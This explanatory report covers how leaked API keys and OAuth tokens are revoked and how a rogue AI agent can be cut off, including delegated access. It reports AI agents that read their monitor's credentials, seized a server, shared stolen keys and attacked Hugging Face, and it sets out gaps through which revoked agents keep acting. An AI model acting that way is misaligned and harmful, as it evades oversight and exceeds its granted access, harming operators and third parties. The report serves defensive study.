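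The finder can send GitHub a list of up to 1,000 tokens, up to 60 times an hour. According to GitHub's *Revocation*, the service rejects requests from anyone who is logged in. GitHub revokes every valid token on the list, records the revocation in the owner's security log and emails the owner. Not even GitHub can reverse the revocation, so the owner has to create a new token.

This amounts to letting anyone who has a secret cancel it. Someone who holds a working token can already do everything the token allows, which may include deleting the owner's code, so cancelling it is usually among the least harmful things they could do. And if a stranger has the token, the owner has already lost control of it. GitHub therefore doesn't have to find out who the finder is or whether they are honest.

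Most mistakes are harmless under this rule. If the finder submits a dummy key from a textbook, nothing happens. Guessing a valid key is also practically impossible. GitHub calculated that its newer OAuth tokens contain 178 bits of randomness, or about 4 × 10⁵³ possibilities. Even with a billion tokens in use, someone making 60,000 guesses an hour would need more than 10³⁵ years on average to find one.

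Letting anyone who finds a key revoke it works less well when the key can do little but a lot depends on it. One company told Demir and colleagues that it had deliberately published an AWS key that could only add records to one data stream. The worst a stranger could do with the key was submit junk or run up costs. If AWS let strangers cancel keys, anyone could have shut off the stream altogether, which is more than they could do by using the key.

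But owners can misjudge what their keys can do. A developer of radio transmitter firmware used by many drone and toy makers assured the same researchers that an exposed GitHub token could only read public code. It actually had full access, so a thief could have altered the firmware. The developer then revoked the token. Semgrep recommends that more issuers offer public revocation, but calls it a "double-edged sword" because it may interrupt services that rely on the leaked token.

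An intruder could also use the rule against defenders. On 19 July, OpenAI's agents read credentials for the tool that was monitoring them. If the issuer had accepted anonymous revocation, they could have tried to revoke those credentials to stop responders from monitoring the agents. They might have been able to do worse with the credentials anyway. Still, when the reporter is anonymous and something important may depend on the key, suspending the key would be safer than revoking it.

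The rule's main weakness for rogue agents is that the people who notice the trouble often don't have the key. If the mail company sees the office agent misbehaving, it has the agent's mail tokens but has never seen the ledger key, so it can't prove anything to the ledger company by showing it has the key. A report about an agent's behaviour needs other evidence, and somebody has to judge that evidence.

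### How many leaked keys go on working

Most of the leaked keys that researchers have tracked stayed valid for years. GitGuardian, another company that sells secret scanning, counted 28.6 million new secrets in public GitHub code in 2025. About 1.3 million belonged to AI services, up 81% in a year. In January 2026, the company retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked, according to GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026). A year earlier, the share had been nearly 70%. Of the secrets from 2025, 77% still worked. Owners who don't replace a leaked key in the first year mostly don't seem to replace it later either.

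These figures probably make the reporting scheme look worse than it is. A secret enters the sample only if it works when GitGuardian first tests it, so keys that an issuer cancels within seconds may never be counted. The 64% applies to the keys left after automatic revocation. GitGuardian also can't test about 46% of the secrets it considers critical, because issuers provide no way to check them.

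Truffle Security's sample is skewed in the same way. In August 2026, the company retested 10,616 AWS keys that had worked when its scanners first found them over the previous four years, and 88% still worked. This may be because most of the keys seem to belong to abandoned experiments, where no one is around to read a warning. Among the accounts whose spending the researchers could see, the median for July was three cents. But 768 of the keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

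*Keys on Doormats* is the best test of what a warning achieves, because its authors sent the warnings themselves and then checked the keys every day. They had found 1,748 working keys on public websites, where keys stayed exposed for 12 months on average. They sent 9,746 emails, of which 58% bounced, and eventually reached 1,729 website owners and other companies. The results after two weeks:

| | Before the emails | After 14 days | Change |
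|---|---|---|---|
| Keys still visible on websites | 1,405 | 706 | −50% |
| Keys still working | 1,175 | 865 | −26% |

So owners were about twice as likely to take a key off the page as to cancel it. Removing a key does little good if someone has already copied it or an archive has kept the page. After 172 days, more than half of the keys (660) still worked.

Owners revoked 55% of the AWS keys but only one Telegram key. The researchers suggest that some owners thought removing a leaked key was enough without revoking it, while others used the same key for several purposes and found it hard to replace. Only 70 recipients replied personally. Of the 53 who acknowledged the problem, 39 had not known about it, and around 14 had known but left the key in place.

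This is strong evidence against relying on warnings alone. These warnings were emails from strangers, which people may take for spam, so a message from the issuer should work somewhat better. But AWS's quarantined users suggest that many keys stay in place even after the issuer sends one.

### How quickly thieves arrive

Thieves act on leaked keys much faster than owners do. Researchers often plant live AWS keys to see who takes them, and ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* (2024) lists such tests going back to 2020. The largest recent one appears in Codatus' *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026). Codatus put one key in each of 75 private repositories and made them public for between 60 seconds and 12 hours. Nobody used a key in the first six minutes. Most first uses came at around eight minutes, according to the experiment's author, peternovakdev (a username).

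The table compares this with the Xebia test and with older measurements by the security company Cybenari, which ThreatDown's *Gone in 60 seconds* reports.

| Where the key leaked | Earliest use | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Under 60 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub | 80 seconds | Xebia |
| PyPI, an index of Python software | 119 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub | 127 seconds | ThreatDown |
| GitHub, private repository made public | 6 minutes | Codatus |
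| Pastebin, a site for sharing text | 50 minutes | ThreatDown |
| Web server | 47 hours | ThreatDown |
| Docker Hub, a library of packaged software | 6.9 days | ThreatDown |

These are the fastest times, so a typical thief takes longer. The first use is often harmless in itself. Codatus's busiest visitor only asked AWS whose keys they were, presumably to sort the valuable ones from the rest.

Stolen AI keys are easy to resell. In August 2026, Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described cases in which criminals found exposed keys and connected them within minutes to "transfer stations", which resell access to AI models at a fraction of the official price while the key's owner pays the bill. Charges reached nearly $1 million before the victims noticed and stopped the misuse. Unit 42 does not say how many cases it handled, and it mainly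 sees victims who lost enough to call for help, so this figure doesn't show what victims usually lose.

An issuer that revokes a leaked key within seconds will usually do so before a thief can use it. Emailing the owner is usually too slow, since even an attentive owner needs more than eight minutes to read the email, find out what uses the key and replace it.

### Leaks that GitHub's scheme does not reach

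GitHub reports keys to issuers only when it finds them in public. If it finds a key in a private repository with scanning turned on, it alerts the repository's administrators and the person who added the key, but not the issuer. Most secrets are in private code. GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32% of the internal repositories it scanned, compared with 5.6% of public ones. These secrets are exposed when someone steals the code or makes the repository public. Semgrep warns issuers that GitHub's scheme may miss keys in a repository that changes from private to public, and advises them to also watch for their own keys.

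Even keys in a well-known format can sit on GitHub for months. Krebs on Security's *CISA Admin Leaked AWS GovCloud Keys on Github* (May 2026) reported on a repository holding keys to AWS's cloud for US government customers. A CISA contractor had been adding files to the repository since November 2025.

Ordinary websites and paste sites fall outside the scheme too. Many of the keys in *Keys on Doormats* weren't visible in the source code and appeared only when a tool assembled the finished site, so a repository scan would have missed them. Consumer Reports runs a scanner called KeyDrop that searches the web and automatically reports keys to Google, OpenAI and Stripe. Other large issuers make automatic reporting harder, according to *KeyDrop Scans The Web for Publicly Exposed API Keys*. Thieves were checking the paste site Pastebin within the hour, but Unkey tells its customers that it can't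 inform them of leaks outside GitHub.

Public datasets are a particularly large gap. Ayrey's *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets, of which 11,496 were keys to AI providers. Most had leaked somewhere else first, and people collecting text or code to train models then copied them. One key that somebody pasted into a conversation with ChatGPT ended up in 1,131 datasets. Deleting all those copies is unrealistic, but the issuer could make them useless by cancelling the key.

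Hugging Face scans what its users publish and emails them when it finds a working secret. It revokes its own tokens automatically only for organisations on its Enterprise plan, when someone publishes a token in a public repository or storage area. Ayrey found 787 working Hugging Face tokens that this protection didn't cover, and it may not have covered the 14 that OpenAI's agents found in July either. Since nobody can write to 221,303 owners one at a time, Ayrey asks issuers to accept reports in bulk.

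AI agents create more places where keys can leak. Many agents connect to their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in the protocol's configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 worked. If an agent prints a key into its own log, that copy stays on the operator's machine, which GitHub doesn't scan but malicious software can search. After one outbreak of such software, GitGuardian counted 33,185 different secrets from 6,943 infected machines.

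Scans don't find keys that a thief steals and never publishes, such as METR's. Others come from a company's own storage. In June 2024, for example, Hugging Face noticed unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for their hosted applications, and it advised the affected users to replace them, according to *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*. Criminals also sell AI logins that malware has copied from people's computers. Okta's *Signing in without actually signing in* says that some AI providers have begun to detect this abuse, and that they log the affected users out and remove their payment cards.

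In these cases, somebody has to notice the misuse itself, and buyers can keep it small. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking agent for sale on a closed criminal forum that runs on stolen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keys. The buyer pastes in the keys, picks the targets and sets a budget cap. If the cap is low enough, the keys' owner may never see a jump in spending like the one that hit the developers in Mexico.

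## When a credential is cancelled, when does it stop working everywhere?

Suppose somebody notices the building firm's agent ordering materials on Saturday night and persuades all five providers to cancel its credentials. Whether the agent stops depends on how each relying service checks those credentials. A service that checks the issuer's records at every request will refuse the next one, but a service that relies only on the information inside the credential may keep serving the agent for an hour or more, even if nobody has made a mistake.

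### Why a cancelled token can keep working

API keys are the easiest credentials to cancel. The company that accepts a key normally looks it up in its own records, so a deleted key fails as soon as the company's servers have the updated list. OAuth access tokens are harder to cancel because one company may issue a token that several others accept.

Many access tokens are self-contained. The token states who issued it, what it allows and when it expires, and the issuer signs the whole statement. When an agent presents such a token, the relying service makes three checks:

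1. It checks the signature against the issuer's public key, which it downloaded earlier.
2. It checks that the expiry time has not passed.
3. It checks that the permissions in the token cover the request.

The service checks the token without contacting the issuer, so the check is fast and works even when the issuer's servers are down. But the signature proves only that the issuer once made the statement in the token, and nobody can withdraw a signature already in circulation. The token therefore stays valid until it expires, even if the issuer has since disabled the account or declared the device compromised (API Evangelist, 2026). To refuse the token earlier, the service needs newer information than the token contains.

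### Telling the issuer to cancel a token

OAuth has had a standard way to cancel a token since August 2013, when the IETF published *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009, by Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu). The program holding the token sends it and the program's own login details to the issuer's revocation address. The issuer checks that it gave this token to this program, marks the token as invalid and replies with a success code.

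The standard was meant for tidying up, for example when a user logs out or uninstalls an app. Lodderstedt and colleagues write that it generally isn't intended as a countermeasure against stolen tokens, and its rules are awkward in an emergency. A program can cancel only its own tokens. For the office agent's mail tokens, that program is the agent's, so the firm's administrator would need both the token and the program's login details to send the request. The ledger company could not send it at all. (The mail company can still cancel the tokens on its own initiative, and so can the office manager from her account page.)

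Issuers must support cancelling refresh tokens, but support for cancelling access tokens is optional. An issuer that supports both should cancel the related access tokens when a program cancels a refresh token. Cancelling an access token may leave the refresh token working, so a responder should cancel the refresh token first.

The success code is also easy to misread. The issuer sends the same code for a token it has just cancelled and for one it doesn't recognise, so a responder who pastes in only half a token still gets a success code. Even a correct request changes only the issuer's records. Lodderstedt and colleagues acknowledge that the cancellation may reach some servers later than others, and they leave it to each company to connect its issuer with the services that accept self-contained tokens. They also forbid the program to use the token after the success code arrives, but a thief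 will ignore that rule.

### Asking the issuer at every request

The relying service can instead ask the issuer whether a token is still good. *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection* (Richer, 2015), known as RFC 7662, standardised this exchange. When the agent presents a token, the service forwards it to the issuer, which replies whether the token is active. The issuer may also say what an active token allows and when it expires, but it doesn't explain why a token is inactive, so that an outsider can't learn whether the token expired, was cancelled or never existed.

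If the service checks the token on every request, a cancelled token fails at its next use. Each check requires an extra message, and these add up quickly with agents that make thousands of requests. Richer therefore lets the service keep the result of a check and reuse it for a while. If the service keeps results for a time C, it may accept a cancelled token for up to C, and for C/2 on average if the cancellation comes at a random moment between two checks. Richer suggests that highly sensitive services don't keep results.

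The arrangement fails when the service can't reach the issuer, because the service must then either refuse everybody, including honest users, or accept tokens it can't check. An intruder who can block the connection could exploit the second choice. The service also needs its own login at the issuer, because otherwise a thief could use the same address to test guessed tokens. This is easy to set up within one company, but a service that accepts tokens from hundreds of issuers needs a login at each of them.

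RFC 7009 and RFC 7662 are both Proposed Standards, the entry level of the IETF's standards track, and companies adopt them voluntarily. There doesn't seem to be a public count of how many have.

### Letting tokens expire quickly

The simplest remedy is for the issuer to give the agent access tokens that last only a few minutes, which the agent replaces using its refresh token. To cut the agent off, the issuer refuses the next renewal. Once the last access token expires, every service rejects the agent without needing a message from the issuer, so this works even for services the responders don't know about.

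A token that lasts for a time L can keep working for up to L after the cancellation. If the agent waits for each token to expire before requesting another, and the cancellation comes at a random moment, the token has L/2 left on average. But OAuth lets the agent request a new token earlier. An agent that renews every minute always holds a nearly new token, so it keeps access for close to the full L no matter when the issuer cuts it off.

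The time until a credential stops working everywhere also runs from when the issuer starts refusing renewals, which may be later than the first cancellation. If a responder cancels an hour-long access token at noon but overlooks the refresh token until 12:40, the agent can get a new access token at 12:39 and use it until 13:39.

Short token lifetimes make everybody depend more on the issuer. With five-minute tokens, each agent has to renew 12 times an hour instead of once. If the issuer is down for more than five minutes, every agent stops, including the ones that a hospital or bank relies on. With hour-long tokens, most agents would keep working through a ten-minute outage.

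### Cancelling everything that belongs to one user

RFC 7009 requires the token itself, and a responder may not have it. Aaron Parecki of Okta, which sells login and identity software, has drafted a standard that needs only the name of an account. In Parecki (2026), in *Global Token Revocation*, the exchange runs as follows:

1. A security tool or the customer's identity provider sends the issuer a request that names a user, for example by email address.
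2. The request carries proof of who sent it, preferably a signed statement that is valid for about five minutes.
3. The issuer checks the proof and whether this sender may log out this user.
4. The issuer cancels all the user's refresh tokens, and its access tokens if it can.
5. The issuer makes the user log in again before it grants any new tokens.

This would help with the building firm's mail, because the administrator would not have to find the two tokens. But the agent reads the mail under the office manager's account, so the request would also log her out on every device. The draft covers only OAuth tokens, so the agent's API keys for the model and the ledger would keep working.

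The issuer's reply confirms only that it has accepted the request and begun to act on it. Parecki states that the reply doesn't guarantee that any particular token has stopped working. Cancelling access tokens is optional, since an issuer of self-contained tokens may have no way to do it. The latest version adds an optional second message that the issuer can send when it has finished, intended for security teams that must know this before they go on to the next step.

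Parecki's draft has no formal standing. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and no working group there had adopted this one before it expired in late August 2026. Okta has nevertheless built its Universal Logout product on it. Auth0, Okta's login service for developers, calls the draft a standard and lists Google Workspace, Microsoft Office 365, Salesforce, Slack and Zoom among the applications that Universal Logout can reach.

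That list overstates how widely companies have adopted the draft. For Slack, Salesforce and several others, Okta's *Third-party apps that support Universal Logout* refers to each company's own command for ending sessions, so Okta seems to have connected to them one by one. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the list. Microsoft's applications have only partial support, because Universal Logout cancels their refresh tokens but the user's sessions continue until the access tokens expire, and that time varies by application. Signing a user out of a computer can also be slow. According to Okta's *Universal Logout supported apps and devices*, devices check for the sign-out command every 15 minutes, and only on a "best-effort" basis.

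### Pushing the news to every service

With the Shared Signals Framework, the issuer doesn't wait for anybody to ask. Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues (2025), in *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0*, define a way for companies to send each other signed notices about accounts, sessions and devices. The sender is called a transmitter and the company that gets the notices is a receiver. A notice travels like this:

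1. The receiver sets up a stream, which is a standing subscription, and chooses how it wants to get notices.
2. Something happens to an account, and the transmitter puts a signed notice in the queue of every stream that covers that account.
3. The transmitter pushes the notice to the receiver, or the receiver polls, meaning that it asks from time to time whether anything is waiting.
4. The receiver checks the signature and decides how to respond.

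Two companion standards define the notices. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, or CAEP (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), covers changes during a session. A "session revoked" notice means receivers should stop honouring a session, and other notices report a changed credential or a change in risk level between low, medium and high. *OpenID RISC Profile Specification 1.0* (Scurtescu, Backman and colleagues, 2025) covers problems with whole accounts, such as an account that the provider has disabled or a credential found to be compromised.

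The framework can only partly describe agents. It allows notices about "robotic" account holders as well as human ones, and a notice can name a single token, so the office manager would not be logged out. But CAEP's listed credential types, which include passwords, certificates and security keys, do not include API keys. A transmitter and a receiver can agree to add a type, though each pair would have to do so separately. RISC lists two reasons for disabling an account, "hijacking" and "bulk-account", and neither describes a rogue agent.

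A notice can fail to have any effect in several ways. If either side has paused the stream, notices stay in the queue unsent, as OpenID Foundation's *Make event queueing explicit* (2025) explains. Some streams start out covering no accounts, so the receiver gets no notices about an agent until it adds that agent's account. A receiver may also treat a notice as information only. Tulshibagwale and colleagues let each pair of companies decide whether the receiver must act.

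RISC also lets users opt out of having notices sent about their accounts. A hijacker could do this right after breaking in to stop the warnings, so the standard allows companies to keep exchanging notices for a while after an opt-out request.

The OpenID Foundation approved all three standards as final in September 2025 (OpenID Foundation, 2025). Google already sends RISC notices (Scurtescu et al.). SailPoint, which sells software for managing staff accounts, offers a transmitter that sends session-revoked notices when an employee's status changes, according to its *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)*.

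Two companies that both support the framework may still be unable to read each other's notices. Google's version of RISC uses an outdated name for one field, so receivers need special code to read its notices. Companies first tested their products against the final framework and CAEP in October 2025, according to OpenID Foundation's *Top firms test interoperability of final SSF and CAEP* (2025). The foundation is writing a list of minimum features that every product should have. The working group decided in September 2026 to revise that list and restart its review, according to OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026).

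### How many actions fit into the delay

In July 2026, the agents that attacked Hugging Face averaged about 163 actions an hour, or one every 22 seconds. The table applies that rate to each method. The one-minute and two-second figures are illustrative assumptions.

| How the service finds out | Longest delay | Actions in that time | Average delay | Actions in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token expires | 60 min | 163 | 30 min | 82 |
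| 5-minute token expires | 5 min | 14 | 2.5 min | 7 |
| Service asks the issuer and keeps the answer for 1 minute | 1 min | 3 | 30 s | 1 |
| Service or device polls every 15 minutes | 15 min | 41 | 7.5 min | 20 |
| Pushed notice arrives in 2 seconds | 2 s | Less than 1 | 2 s | Less than 1 |
| Pushed notice is lost, 60-minute token | 60 min | 163 | 30 min | 82 |

Most of the July actions failed, and the average includes two days of preparation, so a busy agent could do far more than the average in half an hour. Even a few actions can be enough to cause harm. After a Hugging Face server leaked its secrets, the agents took 26 minutes to post working credentials where other agents could find them. On average, a 60-minute token would keep working for longer than that after being cancelled.

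Pushed notices look best in the table, but their average delay depends heavily on how often a notice is lost. If a notice takes a time d to arrive and is lost with probability p, the average delay is about (1 − p) × d + p × L/2, where L is the token lifetime. With a two-second delivery, a 1% loss rate and 60-minute tokens, the average is 20 seconds, of which 18 come from lost notices. With five-minute tokens, it falls to 3.5 seconds. An issuer that pushes notices therefore still gains a lot from short-lived tokens.

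The loss rate matters more when many services accept the same token. If each of 20 services has an independent 1% chance of missing the notice, there is an 18% chance that at least one misses it and the agent can continue there.

### When every message arrives and the agent carries on

A company can lose a notice even after acknowledging it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied this with tool gateways, programs that sit between an agent and its tools and admit or refuse each request. A large company may run many gateways, and each keeps its own copy of what the agent is allowed to do. The researchers divide a revocation into six stages:

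- **C0:** The issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** The issuer's system queues a notice.
- **C2:** The receiver acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** The receiver checks and stores the notice.
- **C4:** Every gateway blocks the agent and confirms that it has done so.
- **C5:** During a fixed period afterwards, the agent changes nothing through any of the gateways.

They call a revocation complete only if it has passed C0, C4 and C5. They argue that two cases can look identical up to C3 and then differ. In one, all the gateways block the agent. In the other, the connection to one gateway fails and the agent carries on there. Somebody who can see only the first four stages can't tell the cases apart, so they can't know that the revocation worked.

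To test this, the researchers set up eight gateways and two receivers, each responsible for four gateways. Keycloak, a free identity server with an experimental Shared Signals transmitter, sent a session-revoked notice to both receivers. The researchers then blocked only the link between one receiver and its four gateways. That receiver acknowledged and stored the notice, and Keycloak correctly recorded it as delivered. Its four gateways still admitted all 112 requests sent to them, and each request created a file or a database entry, while the other four gateways refused all 113 of theirs. When the researchers restored the link, all eight gateways blocked the agent.

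The result was the same in 30 rounds on each of two separate sets of machines, and 112 of 225 requests also got through with different access-control software. These results show that a delivery receipt is poor evidence that an agent has stopped, but the 50% rate isn't an estimate of how often such faults occur in real companies, because the researchers chose how to split the requests.

Confirmation from the gateways isn't enough either. The researchers applied three rules to eight test cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule that accepted C3 as the end wrongly passed the other seven. The rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five, because requests had still got through or nobody had finished checking whether they had. The full rule gave the right result in all eight, but the researchers had designed both the rule and the cases.

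Another test used a live agent, running the small model GPT-4.1 mini on ten file and database tasks. Its access was cancelled in the middle of each task, and it was left to decide what to do next. With all the gateways working, the agent made 31 more requests over 20 runs, and the gateways refused every one. With the link to the gateways broken, it made 344 requests, all of which got through, and 145 changed something. The agent completed only four of the 60 runs in the whole experiment, so a more capable one could probably do more damage with as many requests.

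The experiment did not test revocation while a request was in progress. The researchers cancelled the agent's access after its first request had finished and before it saw the result. In practice, a gateway may admit a payment one second before it learns of the revocation, and the bank may complete the payment three seconds later. Under the researchers' definition, that would count as a failure at C5. Blocking the next request would not stop this payment, so the gateway would have to check the agent's access again just before the irreversible step, or cancel the payment while it still can. Liu and colleagues suggest that risky tasks might pause new requests until the gateways have confirmed the revocation, check each request with the issuer, or end the affected part of the task.

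In a separate simulation with 1,000 gateways, the researchers compared ten ways of spreading a cancellation notice when somebody blocks a fifth of the delivery routes. A plain push in the style of CAEP reached only 80% of the gateways. When gateways could also repair gaps by fetching missed notices from each other and from a shared log, the notice reached all of them, and each wrongly admitted fewer than one request on average. Regularly checking a log also worked for every gateway, but each wrongly admitted about 50 requests first. Asking the issuer at every request took 600 messages per gateway, compared with eight for the push with repairs. With half the routes blocked, the push with repairs still worked but needed more messages than the limit the researchers had set in advance. The simulation modelled these methods and did not test real products.

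A responder who wants proof of completion also needs a list of every gateway that might admit the agent. The researchers' method covers only gateways on that list, and they say it can't rule out an unknown one. A company can keep such a list for its own systems. For an agent with access to five companies, somebody would have to combine five lists, and each company would have to report what its gateways did.

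### Keeping the keys away from the agent

An operator can avoid much of this with a credential broker, a vault that keeps the real credentials and attaches them to the agent's requests. The agent sends the broker a request, such as "list unpaid invoices", with a credential that works only at the broker. The broker checks whether the agent is allowed to make that request, adds the ledger key, forwards the request to the ledger company and passes back the answer.

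To stop the agent, the operator sets the broker to refuse its requests. A single broker that checks its own records at each request can block the agent from the next request onwards, however long the underlying key lasts. Other programs that use the same keys can keep running. An outsider who steals the agent's broker credential cannot use it anywhere except at the broker.

But the broker becomes a single point of failure. If it goes down, all the agents behind it stop, because none of them has its own key. If an outsider breaks into it, they get every key, as the attackers who breached Salesloft Drift got tokens for hundreds of its customers. The operator then has to go to each issuer to replace the keys, which is the slow process the broker was supposed to avoid. A rogue agent that can take over a software server, as OpenAI's agents did, might also attack the broker.

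Running several copies of the broker guards against an outage, but a block on an agent then has to reach every copy. Liu and colleagues found the same problem with their gateways. An operator could have every copy check one central list, but that list becomes the single point of failure.

A broker also has no control over credentials that the agent finds on its own. The 14 tokens that OpenAI's agents picked up from a public dataset would have worked without a broker. Brokers are not yet a standard part of agent systems. Servers built on the Model Context Protocol often do a similar job, since the agent logs in to the server and the server logs in to the tool. But the protocol had not fully standardised that second login when South reviewed it in October 2025, and developers often wrote their own solutions.

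### A switch that works inside one organisation

Okta sells a version of its identity software for AI agents, which includes a procedure it calls a kill switch. Okta tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the server that issues its tokens. Once they have disabled all three, the agent can't get new tokens. The tokens it already has keep working until they expire, unless the administrators revoke those too.

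If tokens last 60 minutes, an administrator who completes the three steps but forgets the last one could leave the agent time for another 163 actions at the July rate. Disabling the token server may also stop other programs that get their tokens from it, which is a reason to give each risky agent its own server.

The switch does not go off automatically. As of June 2026, Okta planned to add triggers that respond to an agent's behaviour, but had not released any. It advised customers who need a fast response to set up alerts in their monitoring software and to write down the steps for whoever is on call. At the building firm, the switch would do nothing until the administrator returned on Monday.

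Still, a manual switch can work well in a company with somebody on duty. The same people control the agent's record, the application and the token server, so they can act without anyone else's permission and check whether every step worked. South similarly argues that OAuth in general suits agents inside a single organisation but may fall short when they work across several. If the building firm used Okta, its administrator could cut the agent off from everything that relies on Okta's tokens. But the ledger key would keep working, because the accountant got it directly from the ledger company.

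## What happens to access that an agent has passed on to other agents?

Even if all five providers cancel the office agent's credentials at once, other agents may keep using access that it gave them. An agent often splits a large task into parts and hands each part to another agent, or sub-agent, which needs some access of its own to do the work. Responders have to decide which of these agents should stop too.

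### How one agent gives access to another

The crudest way for an agent to pass on access is to share a copy of a key. OpenAI's agents did this in July, when they posted stolen credentials on a message board they had improvised. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Cancelling a shared key stops every copy from working, so responders don't need to know who has one.

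More careful systems give each sub-agent a separate credential with fewer permissions. The agent can ask the issuer for a narrower token, so the issuer knows about every token it may later have to cancel. With some newer token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent can make the narrower token itself without contacting anyone. This is faster, but the issuer may never learn that the sub-agent exists. South calls revoking these tokens a largely unsolved problem, because nobody has a clear way to pass a cancellation down a chain of them.

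### One graph and two opposite mistakes

Researchers describe delegation as a graph. The people and organisations that authority comes from are its roots, the agents are its other nodes, and each grant of access is an edge, drawn as an arrow from giver to receiver. Suppose the building firm keeps its invoices with an online storage company, and the graph for reading them looks like this:

```
Firm ────────> Office agent ────────> Delivery agent
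                    │
                    v
Accountant ──> Bookkeeping agent ───> Tax agent
```

A haulage company runs the delivery agent, and the other three agents run on the firm's computers. The accountant has a separate right to inspect the invoices, so the bookkeeping agent has permission from two sources.

The firm now withdraws its grant to the office agent. The office agent and the delivery agent should stop, because all their authority came through that grant. The bookkeeping and tax agents should keep working, because the accountant still authorises them. The table compares four ways to withdraw the grant.

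| What the firm cancels | Agents wrongly left working | Agents wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Only the office agent's credential | Delivery | None |
| Everything below the office agent | None | Bookkeeping, tax |
| Everything below it on the firm's own computers | Delivery | Bookkeeping, tax |
| Every agent with no other source of authority | None | None |

Cancelling all the access an agent has passed on, directly or through other agents, is called cascading revocation. It works when each agent gets its access from only one other agent, but when agents share helpers, it also stops the work those helpers are doing for others. A cascade that ends at the firm's own boundary also leaves access that was passed to agents outside the firm active.

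### The rule in VERA

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, set out how to get the result in the table's last row. VERA, published in August, is a proposed set of rules and software for withdrawing one grant between agents. It has five requirements:

1. A revocation names the grant being withdrawn, and not a whole credential, agent or branch.
2. An agent with another valid source of authority stays active.
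3. An agent that has lost every source of authority stops, even if another organisation runs it.
4. A relying service can check the result from signed evidence it already has.
5. Several revocations made together give the correct joint result.

An agent stays active as long as at least one unbroken path of valid grants leads to it from a root. If G is the graph and e is the withdrawn grant, the agents to stop are

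reach(G) − reach(G without e),

where "reach" means every node that someone can get to from a root by following the arrows. In the example, all four agents are reachable at first. Without the firm's grant, only the bookkeeping and tax agents are, through the accountant, so the office and delivery agents stop.

The storage company can check this itself. For each surviving agent, it gets a path of signed grants that nobody has revoked. For each agent that must stop, it gets a signed list of every grant the agent has accepted, and each of those grants must either be revoked or come from another agent that must stop. It then checks both groups against a signed list of everyone who had the permission, to make sure no agent is missing. Without these lists, someone dishonest could leave out the accountant's grant and make it look as if the bookkeeping agent had lost its access. The prototype caught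 all 40 attempts to leave out information in this way.

The rule applies only when any one source of authority is enough to authorize an agent. If the firm and the accountant both had to approve an agent, losing either approval should stop it, so the rule would need a different formula.

### Two revocations at the same moment

Suppose the firm withdraws its grant to the office agent at the same time as the accountant withdraws hers to the bookkeeping agent. One server processes the firm's request and stops the office and delivery agents. Another processes the accountant's request using the same original graph and stops no agents, because in that graph the bookkeeping agent still has a path from the firm through the office agent. Together the servers stop only two agents, although none of the four has any authority once both grants are withdrawn.

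Each server relied on a path that the other was removing. A system can avoid this by removing all the withdrawn grants before it checks which agents are still reachable. Handling the requests one at a time also works if the second calculation uses the graph left by the first.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 39,991 sets of two to four grants in random graphs. Adding up the separate results missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. They chose grants leading to agents with several parents, so this isn't an estimate of how often the problem would occur in practice. But the error matters when responders revoke many grants at once, as they are likely to do in a serious incident.

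### What the prototype measured

The researchers ran 25 small workflows 20 times each in LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, and recorded 2,000 signed grants. In 13 of the 25 workflows, at least one agent had more than one parent. The researchers then withdrew 1,960 grants, one at a time. A full cascade stopped the right agents in only 35.7% of cases. A cascade limited to one organisation stopped the right agents in 49% of cases, but missed at least one agent in all 880 cases where the revocation should have crossed an organisational boundary.

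VERA was right every time, but the researchers had used its rule to define the right answer, so the result shows only that the software follows the rule. They also wrote the workflows themselves. They then extracted 47 graphs from 28 applications by other developers, and 31 had a node with more than one parent, which is better evidence that shared agents are common. However, 29 of those graphs contained loops, which VERA can't handle until somebody separates the repeated runs.

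Speed doesn't seem to be an obstacle. For a graph of 2,000 agents, the prototype found the agents to stop in about two milliseconds and checked the proof in under half a second. Those times don't include delivering the revocation to the service, which VERA leaves to other systems.

### A dangerous agent with a second grant

Now suppose the bookkeeping agent starts sending invoices to strangers. The firm has the office agent's grant to it withdrawn, but the accountant's grant is still valid, so under VERA the bookkeeping agent keeps its access. That makes sense if the firm is just ending a project, because the accountant hasn't changed her mind. In an emergency, though, the agent should lose its access. The accountant authorised it before anybody knew it was dangerous, so her grant is no evidence that it is safe now.

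To stop the agent itself, responders must remove every arrow that leads to it. The bookkeeping and tax agents then lose their access, while the office and delivery agents keep theirs. Liu and colleagues accept that revoking a whole agent is sometimes appropriate, such as when a key is compromised. But VERA accepts a revocation only from the organisation that made the grant, and in tests it rejected all 500 revocations signed by anyone else. This protects the accountant from saboteurs, and it also means the storage company would reject the firm's attempt to withdraw her grant while she is on a plane.

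An emergency therefore needs a separate command that stops an agent no matter who authorised it. Suspension would suit this well, because the accountant's grant could resume if the alarm was false. VERA's rule would still help find the sub-agents that depend entirely on the suspended agent.

### Jobs and data already passed on

Stopping the right agents may not stop the work they have started. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a case where a worker agent has authority from two roots and queues a job under the first root's authority. The first root then withdraws its authority, but the worker stays active under the second, and the queued job may go ahead as if the second root had approved it.

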